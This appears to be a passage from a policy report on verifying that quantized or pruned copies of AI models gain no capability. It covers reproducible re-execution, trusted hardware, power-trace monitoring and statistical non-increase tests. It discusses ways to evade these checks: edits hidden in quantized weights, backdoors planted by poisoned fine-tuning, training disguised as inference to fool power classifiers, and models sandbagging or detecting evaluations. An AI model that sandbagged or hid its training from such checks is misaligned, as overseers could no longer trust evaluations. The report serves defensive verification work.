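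Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips. For one type of block in a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced every intermediate value from four kinds of GPU. Inspectors may therefore not need the same kind of hardware as the company, although the program runs far more slowly than a GPU.

These experiments tested inference, and their results apply to some compression methods better than others. Expert pruning is the easiest case. It needs only forward passes and a ranking, and small numerical differences rarely change a ranking, so inspectors should usually delete the same experts and end up with the same copied weights. GPTQ also uses forward passes, but then does matrix arithmetic that Cankaya did not test. It also rounds billions of values, and some will be so close to a rounding boundary that a small numerical difference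 changes the result. SignRound needs backward passes, where order-dependent addition is more common, though Cankaya notes that repeatable alternatives exist and that leading developers already prefer them for training.

| Operation | What inspectors repeat | Closest evidence that they can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Division and rounding | An 8-bit format matched on two types of processor in the cross-machine test by Liu and Tsai |
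| Rounding with a scale search | Rounding plus comparison of scales | Three formats matched after Liu and Tsai changed one compiler setting |
| Expert pruning | Forward passes and a ranking | Cankaya repeated inference exactly, including on mixture-of-experts models |
| GPTQ | Forward passes and matrix arithmetic | Exact repetition of the forward passes only |
| SignRound | Forward and backward passes | Recomputation of fine-tuning within a numerical tolerance |

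Calibration statistics can also be hard to reproduce exactly. Some llama.cpp formats use an importance matrix, a file that records how strongly the calibration data activates different parts of the model. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the published data and the right software release. None of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, though the typical difference was only about 0.005 percent. When they quantized the model with the recomputed matrix, 141 of its 335 weight tensors (arrays of weights) came out different.

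They conclude that inspectors must obtain the original importance matrix and record its hash. That makes the rounding reproducible, but the company could have invented the matrix. A safe harbor should also require inspectors to recompute the matrix from the approved data and confirm that the company's version matches within a small tolerance. Inspectors would then use the company's version to repeat the rounding exactly. The company could still adjust the matrix within the tolerance, but that would give it much less freedom than adjusting the weights.

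### Close matches are weaker evidence

If exact repetition is impossible, inspectors can accept a result that is nearly the same. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to fine-tuning by a cloud provider whose customer cannot see the weights. The provider divides the run into blocks of a few layers and a few training steps, then records hashes of the values at each block's boundaries. The customer later picks some blocks, and protected hardware recomputes them and checks that the results agree within a tolerance. For a model with 14 billion weights, the record-keeping slowed fine-tuning by 11 to 28 percent.

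The same scheme could cover SignRound's short run of gradient descent. The safety of the tolerance depends on the numerical precision. When Jin and colleagues checked inference in BF16, honest rounding errors were often as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter the output. In FP32 the errors were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller and easy to distinguish from an attacker's changes. For fine-tuned weights, the attacks they tried needed changes far larger than the honest differences, even in BF16.

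An attacker can hide deliberate edits in a quantized file. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million edits, each moving a weight by one step of the 4-bit grid, could pass as ordinary differences between machines. In a targeted attack, they made small changes to only the stored numbers for a single word. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. An exact comparison would have caught all of these edits.

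An even looser rule would only limit how far each weight may move from the parent. This would be simple to check, but training can move weights less than rounding does. In the 4-bit format that Liu and Tsai tested, the gap between adjacent values is typically 0.27 of the standard deviation of the surrounding weights, so rounding can shift a weight by up to about 0.13 of a standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how far weights move during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. No weight moved by more than 0.01 of a standard deviation in a 14-billion-weight model trained for 200 steps, or in a 32-billion-weight model trained for 100 steps through small adapters. A limit loose enough to allow 4-bit rounding would allow shifts more than ten times as large as these, so it would not exclude that training.

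*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed the weights only slightly. The relative difference before and after training was about 0.0014 in both models tested, well below the difference after ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

Inspectors also cannot count on rounding to remove whatever a model has secretly learned. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that when models that had picked up a preference through fine-tuning were quantized to 4 bits, 99.4 to 99.8 percent of the change in their weights survived, measured along its original direction. The earlier example of the unlearned weight helps explain how. Only about 8 percent of such small edits cross a rounding boundary, but each of those moves its weight by a full step of the grid, so the average movement stays the same. Behavior can still change, as the failures of unlearning showed, and two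 quantizers in this study had opposite effects on the learned preference. A company that fine-tuned a model and then rounded it could therefore keep much of what it had added while staying within a movement limit. Re-executing the declared operation from the registered parent would expose the difference.

### Why a compute cap is not a substitute

Another shortcut would be to exempt any operation that uses very little computation. Calibration is certainly cheap. At two operations per weight per token, running Singh's samples through a model with 70 billion weights takes

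2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 128 × 2,048 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

This calibration takes about 1/270,000 of the 10²² FLOP at which the Scher draft begins to require approval. At the speed the draft assumes for an H100, one chip could do it in about 36 seconds, and could run SignRound, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in a little over 20 minutes. Inspectors would also have to load the model and set up the software, but the computation is short enough for them to repeat the operation in full.

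A cap low enough to be useful would still allow some training. Training this model takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, including the backward pass. A cap of 10¹⁸ FLOP would already exclude SignRound but still allow training on about 2.4 million tokens. Even a cap equal to the compute used by the calibration pass would allow training on about 87,000 tokens.

A few million tokens can be enough to do harm. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that used 1,401 poisoned training examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase switches on. At 500 tokens each, those examples would total 0.7 million tokens, less than a third of what the 10¹⁸ cap allows. A compute cap therefore cannot distinguish calibration from a short, carefully chosen fine-tuning run.

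### Checking weights that must stay secret

Inspectors need the parent's weights to repeat the operation, but a company that sells access to its model will not want to hand them over, and a rival government would be even more reluctant. One answer, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to rerun part of a declared workload in a data center that all parties trust not to leak, though the paper calls this a tall order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists small computing clusters that both sides can secure as one of the technologies that still need development.

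Compression is less demanding for such a facility than most workloads. A parent model with 70 billion weights fits on one server, and the job takes minutes. The parties could lock the server in a guarded room without a network connection and let the inspectors take out only the list of matching hashes. The parties would still have to agree that the server could be trusted to run the check and report the results correctly.

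#### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement of which program it ran on which inputs. An inspector could approve a quantization program, have it run in the company's data center, and receive a signed statement with the hashes of the parent and the derivative.

Round-to-nearest quantization needs less protected memory than running a whole model, because it can process one weight tensor at a time. Jin and colleagues found that training a small image model entirely inside trusted hardware took about 30 times as long as normal, and that larger language models did not fit. But they know of no model with a single tensor too large for the protected memory. Security is a harder problem, because *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against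 well-resourced governments. Trusted hardware is therefore a reasonable choice for domestic regulation but a weak basis for a treaty between rivals.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The inspector has to trust the mathematics but not a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a specified training program turned a particular starting model into the released one. The public inputs are a hash of the starting model, a description of the program that includes its policy on random seeds, and a commitment to the data. A safe harbor would need the same kind of proof for a quantization program.

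Checking such a proof is quick but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review the costs:

- One system takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights.
- Another takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of adapter fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.
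- A newer system, called Attestable, proves inference on a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second, according to its vendor.

The first system would take about 29 hours to prove the forward passes for 128 calibration samples on the 13-billion-weight model. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-weight model would take about six days. Attestable would take about 80 minutes to prove the same number of tokens through its smaller model. A company could accept either delay for a model it compresses once. SignRound would take much longer to prove, because the proof would also have to cover its backward passes.

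Neither estimate includes the rounding itself, and none of the systems that Xia and colleagues tabulate proves a compression. The provers they measured first convert a model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values, so the proof would cover a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs. The company would probably have to calibrate in that arithmetic from the start. Proofs look most practical for plain rounding, which needs only one division and one rounding check per weight, but nobody seems to have published how much computation this would take for 70 billion weights.

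#### Signed records

Signatures are the cheapest option and the weakest. Developers already use tools such as Sigstore to sign hashes of the files they release. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the publisher made it, so a company that had secretly fine-tuned its 4-bit copy could still sign it.

A draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force goes further by recording hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. Liu and Tsai note that neither this draft nor the other standards they examined requires a record of the calibration input or enough detail to recreate the software environment. If the signed record included both, it could serve as the declaration that inspectors test. Liu and Tsai also recommend that independent rebuilders publish their results in a log that nobody can edit undetected.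 For secret models, only inspectors with access to the weights could contribute to the log.

### What power measurements can tell an inspector

Re-execution checks only the files that a company declares. It cannot detect an undeclared training run, so inspectors also need some way to see what the chips were doing, which could include measuring their power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Using only these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because power draw changes when the software updates the weights. An operator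 cannot falsify an outside probe's readings the way it could falsify the chip's own.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the others. The classifier caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth, which mixed occasional updates to small adapters into a stream of ordinary inference, was caught only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the models for which they list figures.

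The study's recordings included no quantization or pruning, so how the classifier would label these operations is a guess. GPTQ and expert pruning would probably resemble inference while they processed calibration data, and SignRound would probably resemble training. The probe also cannot reveal which model was running or what it was learning. Inspectors could use it mainly to test whether a declaration is plausible. A GPTQ run should take only minutes of chip time, so if a company declares one and the probe records six hours of apparent training just before it, inspectors should ask what else the company did. They should not treat the probe as a replacement for re-execution, especially since all the study's recordings came from one chip.

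### A faithful copy of a bad parent

An exact match proves that the company performed the declared operation on the registered parent, but not that the operation or the parent was harmless. A developer can start with a malicious model and adjust its weights, without changing the values they round to, until the parent behaves well. The rounded copy doesn't change, so it is still malicious. Liu and Tsai say their protocol can't detect such attacks, because the developer quantized the parent as declared and inspectors repeating the operation would reproduce the malicious file. When they tried the published code for one of these attacks on a very small model, it did not produce a working attack, but they do not take this as evidence of safety.

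The same thing can happen without bad intent, because a 4-bit copy that had regained the material its parent model had unlearned would also pass re-execution.

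## Testing that capability has not risen

Re-execution cannot rule out a rise in capability, so certifiers also have to compare what the two models can do. The closest existing test is in the European Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 2 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* excuses a company from some work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed scrutiny. The independent experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to meet its obligations.

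### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The Code calls the older model a safe reference model. It must have reached the market before the chapter was published, or the company must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know the model well enough to judge it, which the Code presumes for the company's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

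The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. The Code names four that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
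- The company knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The last condition could exclude a compressed copy with weaker refusals even if its scores had not changed. The Code treats each version of a model as a separate model for these comparisons, so a company could use the 16-bit parent as the reference for its 4-bit copy.

A company whose model qualifies does not have to use independent evaluators for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the report updates it must make every six months for its most capable models under the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it does not have to publish summaries of its safety documents either. The company still has to justify to the AI Office its claim that the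 model qualifies. If the reference model later stops qualifying as one, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it had skipped.

The Code gives no numerical threshold for "negligible", which is a serious gap for a safe harbor. A company that reads "margin of error" statistically could excuse a larger rise by using a shorter test, because the error grows as the number of questions falls. The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and leaves them to judge how a score relates to a danger. It requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but doesn't explain how to calculate one.

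### Profiles and matching answers

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure how much a modified model differs from its original. One is to compare capability profiles, which give each model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains. Testers estimate the level from how often the model succeeds at each degree of difficulty. The difference between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences in the four domains.

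Ignoring the sign makes sense for their question, which is whether a model has become a different one. A safe harbor needs to know whether the model has become stronger. Here are two invented copies of the same parent:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Sum of all changes | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | | |
| Copy A | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
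| Copy B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the authorities limited the sum to 1.0, they would reject copy A, which got worse at everything, and accept copy B, which improved. A one-sided measure avoids this by counting only rises:

largest rise = max(0, C′₁ − C₁, C′₂ − C₂, C′₃ − C₃, C′₄ − C₄),

where C is the parent's level in a domain and C′ the copy's. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a two-sided version of this, the largest change in any domain, but preferred the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. A certifier who always measures from the original parent doesn't need that property.

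Even a one-sided profile could miss a narrow gain. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profiles suit broad changes in behavior, not improvement at only a few tasks. They recommend profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. A safe harbor has to detect even a gain confined to virology, so it also needs tests on specific subjects.

Their other measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares the two models' answers question by question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced it to study what happens when AI models grade or train one another. The formula is

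CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would.

A certifier cannot tell from CAPA alone whether a copy has become more or less capable than its parent. Suppose the parent answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. One copy gets ten of those wrong and scores 50, while another corrects ten of the parent's mistakes and scores 70. All other answers stay the same, so each copy agrees with the parent on 90 questions. For the improved copy, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.46, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.81. For the weakened copy, CAPA is 0.84.

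This example counts only each model's chosen answer. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so even an exact copy can score low. If a parent gave 70 percent to the right option and 10 percent to each of the other three on every question, observed and chance agreement would both be 0.52, and an exact copy would have a CAPA of zero. Real models are surer of some answers than others, so their copies would score above zero, but a certifier should still compare the modified model's CAPA against the parent with the parent's CAPA against itself.

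CAPA works better as a way to identify where closer testing is needed. If agreement is unusually low in one subject, testers can examine that subject and count how many answers went from wrong to right. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure because they consider setting one a policy choice.

### Showing that any rise is small

Developers often report no significant difference from the original model as evidence that compression did no harm. That result only means that chance could explain any difference, and it is easy to get with a short test. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares 8-bit and 3-bit copies of a 7-billion-weight model on 67 tasks that involve using software tools in Polish. Only the 8-bit copy solved seven of the tasks, and only the 3-bit copy solved another eight. The p-value was 1.000, which is no evidence of a difference.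 But a standard calculation on the same counts shows that the 3-bit copy's success rate could plausibly be up to 11 percentage points higher.

A rule that accepted such results would reward companies for testing less. The authorities should instead set a non-increase margin, the largest rise they will treat as no rise, and require the company to show that the true rise is smaller. The usual tool is a 95 percent upper confidence bound, a figure that testers calculate so that it falls below the true rise only 5 percent of the time. The copy passes if the bound is below the margin. This test counts uncertainty against the company and gives the Code's "sufficiently wide safety margin" a definite size.

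A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on Korean and English puzzles. For four models the difference was significant but at most 4.8 points, well within the study's 10-point margin.

The authorities have to set the margin before anyone sees the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from its own data, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original. None had a margin declared beforehand, and none came with the question-by-question results for the relevant tasks, which outsiders would need to check the claim.

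### A paired test, worked through

The most efficient comparison gives both models the same questions. Those that both get right or both get wrong show no change, so testers need to count only the rest. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this idea to detect losses after compression, and reversing the direction gives a test for gains. If the copy gains g right answers and loses l out of n questions, then

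- the measured change is (g − l) / n
- its standard error, when the change is small, is about √(g + l) / n
- the upper bound is the measured change plus 1.645 standard errors.

Suppose there are 6,200 questions and the models differ in correctness on 620 of them. The standard error is √620 / 6,200, or 0.40 points, so the upper bound lies 0.66 points above the measured change. With a one-point margin, four possible results would look like this:

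| Answers gained | Answers lost | Measured change | Upper bound | Significant rise? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 337 | −0.87 | −0.21 | No | Yes |
| 318 | 302 | +0.26 | 0.92 | No | Yes |
| 325 | 295 | +0.48 | 1.14 | No | No |
| 345 | 275 | +1.13 | 1.79 | Yes | No |

The third copy shows no significant rise, but it fails because a true rise of more than a point is still plausible.

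To plan a test, the certifier also has to decide how often an unchanged copy should pass. Statisticians call this the test's power, and 80 percent is a common choice. Singh's planning formula then gives the number of questions:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m².

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and m is the margin. With 1.645, a copy whose true rise equals the margin has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and 0.842 gives the test 80 percent power. If d is 10 percent and the margin is one point, the test needs 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 6,200 questions. With a three-point margin, it needs about 690.

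Singh uses this formula for a two-sided test, which has to rule out large falls as well as large rises. The formula is too optimistic for that test, because an unchanged model would pass both halves only about 60 percent of the time. It is correct for the one-sided test that a safe harbor needs.

Ten percent is a realistic value for d. Kübler and colleagues found that 4-bit copies of two smaller models differed from their parents on 10.6 and 12.6 percent of questions, and 8-bit copies on 3 to 9 percent. Singh's typical figure on MMLU, the broad academic exam, is 14 percent, which raises the requirement for a one-point margin to 8,656 questions. Short tests can support only much wider margins. With d at 10 percent, the 115 programming problems in the agent study by Mehboob and colleagues would support a margin of about seven points, and 30 AIME problems about 14.

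Most copies that have only been compressed would pass more easily than an unchanged model, because compression usually lowers accuracy. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, one 4-bit copy scored 0.87 points below its parent. A copy with a true loss of that size would need only about 1,800 questions to have the same 80 percent chance of passing.

The margin can't be zero, because a certifier who allowed no measured rise could reject a model that hadn't been modified. Kübler and colleagues also reran an unmodified Llama model, sometimes with different software or chips. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and its score on one benchmark rose by 0.53 points just from moving to another type of chip.

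A margin in percentage points works less well for tests where success is rare. If a parent model completes 1 percent of simulated cyberattacks and the copy completes 3 percent, the rise is only two points, but an attacker using the copy would succeed three times as often. For these tests, the authorities should limit the ratio between the two success rates as well as the difference.

Whatever the margin, a pass certifies only the file tested, not the method that produced it. Singh made five GPTQ copies of each of four models, changing only the sample of calibration text. MMLU scores among copies of the same model varied by 1.6 to 6.4 points. A company that tested one copy and released another could therefore miss a rise larger than the margin.

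### Testing many subjects at once

Requiring a separate test for each dangerous subject makes it more likely that a harmless copy will be rejected. A test with 80 percent power fails an unchanged model one time in five, so if 20 such tests were independent, an unchanged model would pass them all only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰ = 0.012). Real tests overlap, which raises the chance of passing, but a safe harbor that often rejected harmless copies would be of little use.

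The table shows several ways to restore the overall chance to 80 percent, still with 10 percent of answers differing:

| Remedy | Questions needed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 20 tests and the one-point margin | About 15,500 per test, or 310,000 in all | Very expensive, and few subjects have that many good questions |
| Keep 20 tests of 6,200 questions | 124,000 in all | The margin has to widen to about 1.6 points |
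| Pool 20 equal subjects into one score | 6,200 in all | A ten-point rise in one subject moves the pooled score by only half a point |
| Run five tests with a three-point margin | About 1,250 per test, or 6,300 in all | The other subjects have no guarantee |

The last option seems the most practical for plain rounding. It would use one test for general ability and one for each of the four risks named in the Code. Calibrated methods should have a tighter margin, because their sample data give a company more ways to influence the result.

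For the remaining subjects, certifiers could adapt another test from Kübler and colleagues. It finds the subject with the largest fall relative to its expected noise, then uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce a fall that large. Certifiers would look for the largest rise instead. This gives weaker protection than a full test, because a subject passes unless there is evidence of a rise, but it needs fewer questions and could help certifiers decide where a full test is worth the money.

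A company that fails should not be able to keep retaking the test. A copy with a true one-point rise has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test with a one-point margin, but a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five. The authorities should fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one stricter to compensate. Requiring a copy to pass tests in several subjects doesn't create this problem, because a rise in any one subject is enough to fail the copy.

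Certifiers can save money by dropping questions on which a model and its modified copy are unlikely to differ. Kübler and colleagues ran a parent model ten times on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions, while adding some randomness to its answers. The model was either always right or always wrong on 5,604 questions. The other questions included 86 percent of those on which a 4-bit copy later differed from the parent. Dropping all 5,604 is sensible when testing for losses. When testing for gains, certifiers should drop only the questions that the parent always gets right, because a new skill would show up on the questions it always gets wrong. They would also have to adjust the margin, since the same number of changed answers makes up a larger share of a shorter exam.

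### Giving both models the same chance

These calculations assume that testers elicit each model's abilities equally well. The parent's scores may date from its release, when testers had poorer prompts and tools. If they test the copy with better prompts and tools, it will seem more capable than the parent even if compression changed nothing.

Giving the copy more attempts than its parent can be enough to cause a large false alarm. Suppose both models have a 20 percent chance of solving any given problem in one try. If the parent gets one try per problem, it scores 20 percent. If the copy gets five tries and needs only one to succeed, it scores 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Such differences in test conditions are plausible in practice, since the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records flexible limits on output length in cybersecurity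 tests and five-attempt scores in weapons-related tests.

Undertesting the copy is the more dangerous mistake, because it can hide a rise. In experiments by Kübler and colleagues, a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 17.7 percent, while its parent scored 57.2 percent. A bug in the software that ran the copy was probably to blame, since the loss was much smaller in a spot check with other software. A certifier who trusted the first score would have passed the copy by a margin of more than 39 points. Testers should therefore check their setup before certifying a copy whose score has fallen unexpectedly far.

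Identical test settings can handicap a compressed copy more than its parent, for example if they limit output tightly or provide no tools. Testers should spend the same time and effort on each model, adjust the prompts and tools for each separately, and then compare the best setups on new questions, because reusing the questions on which they chose the setups would inflate both scores. They should also give both models the same number of attempts. A copy that is cheaper to run can make more attempts for the same money, but that is a difference in deployability rather than capability.

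The Code sets a reasonable minimum for this work. It requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and to match how users are expected to run it. Its suggested methods include fine-tuning, which a strict limit on training would forbid. A safe harbor would therefore need an exception for testers, perhaps like the one for safety evaluations in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

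The testers' independence matters too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited model access, technical information and time. It argues that broader access would reduce both missed dangers and overestimates. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and testers should have the model version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code waives outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model, so a company that benefits from this status can itself run the comparison used to establish it. A safe harbor should still require outside testers for any operation that needs a capability test, or at least let them repeat a sample of the company's tests.

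### What a passed test can miss

Testers can't cover every ability. If they tested 59 subjects chosen at random from a long list and found no rise in any of them, they could be 95 percent confident that capability had risen in fewer than 5 percent of the subjects on the list. This assumes perfect tests, and the subjects where capability had risen could still include a dangerous one. Certifiers should therefore test the most dangerous subjects and any material that the developer tried to make the parent forget, then sample the rest at random. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behavior without a fixed list of questions.

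A benchmark can be too easy to show a rise. If the parent already scores 98 percent, no copy can gain more than two points, so every copy would satisfy a three-point margin. Certifiers need questions that the parent often gets wrong. But very hard questions can also miss a rise, because a model can come much closer to a solution and still score zero.

Faulty scoring can also make a test uninformative. Kübler and colleagues left a mathematics benchmark out of their results for the 70-billion-weight Llama model because even the parent model scored close to zero. They attribute the low score to a mismatch in how the software read the model's answers. A certifier who kept that benchmark might have taken two scores near zero as evidence that capability had not risen.

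Some models may also recognize a test and behave differently. The European Commission's chapter lists the ability to detect an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk, and requires testers to minimize sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. If the parent and the copy both sandbag, their scores can match even though the copy is more capable. If compression disrupts the sandbagging, the copy can score higher without having gained any capability, and scores alone do not distinguish this from a real gain. Testers can vary how artificial the tasks look and fine-tune both models to perform at their best, but neither step guarantees that the scores reflect what the models can do.

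Re-execution makes these gaps less worrying, but a clean test result is still worth less when the parent's training history is unclear.

### Why comparisons should return to the original parent

A company may transform the same model several times, for example by removing some experts, quantizing the result, and later making a still smaller version for another chip. If certifiers compare each copy only with the one before it, the allowed increases add up. If the original model scores 60 percent and each comparison allows a one-point increase, five successive copies could each pass while the last scores 65 percent.

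Sampling error makes the full five points unlikely in the 6,200-question test, because a copy with a true one-point rise passes only 5 percent of the time. But a copy with a true rise of 0.34 points passes half the time, and five such rises add up to 1.7 points. Longer tests are more precise, so a copy can pass with a rise closer to the full margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that its own bounds do not limit the slow buildup of small effects over repeated generations.

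If certifiers compare every copy with the original parent, the total allowance stays at one point no matter how many steps the company takes. The company then has to keep the parent runnable, and testers have to run it again whenever their methods improve. They could identify the right file by the hash the company filed for re-execution.

The Code partly prevents such chains, because a reference model must either predate the chapter or have completed a full risk assessment. It does not specify whether an assessment still counts as full if the company shortened it by relying on an earlier reference model. A safe harbor should bar a derivative from serving as the reference for another derivative unless the authorities have approved the first as a model in its own right.

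Comparing each copy with the original parent also helps if the parent loses its standing, for example because testers discover a dangerous ability they had missed. A non-increase certificate shows only that a copy is not meaningfully more capable than its parent, so it gives no assurance of safety once the parent turns out to be dangerous. If every certificate names the original parent, the authorities can identify all the affected copies at once.

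The Code's six-month period would not suit a safe harbor well. Under the Code, a company can use that time to look for another reference model. A derivative has only one parent, so the company would need a full assessment of the copy instead. Six months is also a long time to leave a dangerous file available for download. The authorities should be able to suspend distribution immediately and let the company apply for separate approval afterward.

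## When compression makes a dangerous model easier to run

A compressed copy can pass every capability test against its parent and still add risk, because more people can run it. The tests described so far do not measure deployability, which is how little hardware, money and time someone needs to run or move a model. Compression is meant to improve deployability, so almost every useful derivative will be easier to run or move than its parent.

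In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson of MIT contrasts two situations. If only big models have advanced capabilities, a few companies and countries dominate, and the priority is to prevent theft of the weights. If small models have those capabilities too, the technology spreads widely, including to poorer countries and cybercriminals. Compressing a big model moves the world partway from the first situation toward the second.

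### Memory for a trillion weights

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up 2,000 GB. Each halving of the bits halves the memory:

| Bits per weight | Memory for one trillion weights | H100 chips needed to hold them | Largest model that fits in 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 640 billion weights |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 1.28 trillion weights |
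| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 2.56 trillion weights |
| 2 | 250 GB | 4 | 5.12 trillion weights |

These figures cover only the weights. A running model also needs working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for each token so far. This memory grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

The last column uses 1,280 GB because that is the memory of 16 H100s, the threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under that agreement, a group of connected AI chips must be in a declared, monitored facility if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. At 16 bits, the trillion-weight model does not fit in the memory of any unmonitored cluster. At 8 bits, it fits with 280 GB to spare, so anyone with that copy could run it on unmonitored chips.

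Scher and colleagues designed the memory limit to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run across many small clusters, not to control who runs a model. They chose 16 chips partly because smaller groups are harder to find. They say the authorities might have to lower the limit to eight chips, or 640 GB. That would bring the 8-bit copy back under monitoring, but not the 4-bit copy. A limit low enough to cover a 2-bit copy would also cover some expensive desktop computers.

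The rule has another gap that does not depend on compression. It counts accelerator memory (the memory attached to AI chips), but programs such as llama.cpp can keep most of a model in a computer's ordinary memory. A server with 2,000 GB of ordinary memory and one graphics card could probably run the 16-bit model, slowly, without counting as a monitored cluster. Compression therefore makes unmonitored use faster and cheaper, but such use is sometimes possible without it.

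Compression speeds up a model by reducing the amount of data the computer has to read. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, give the example of a 70-billion-weight model that takes up 38 GB at 4 bits. The computer has to read all 38 GB to produce each token, so an Apple machine that reads 400 GB a second produces about 10 tokens a second. At 16 bits, the same model takes up 140 GB, and the machine would produce fewer than three tokens a second.

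Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion of them at a time. The main obstacle to running such models is often fitting all the weights in memory, and quantization reduces the amount of memory they need.

### Two weaker attempts against one stronger one

Suppose a 16-bit parent solves 30 percent of a set of problems on one attempt, and an 8-bit copy solves 28 percent. In the memory that holds the parent, an operator can fit two copies and let each make an attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

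1 − (1 − 0.28)² = 1 − 0.72² ≈ 48 percent.

The copy is slightly less likely than its parent to succeed on each attempt, but it is much more capable per unit of hardware because the same hardware can run more attempts. If the parent succeeds 30 percent of the time and a 4-bit copy succeeds 26 percent of the time, four attempts by the copy would have a 70 percent chance of at least one success. The copy could lose much of its ability and still match the parent's 30 percent, with a success rate per attempt of about 16 percent if it makes two attempts or about 9 percent if it makes four.

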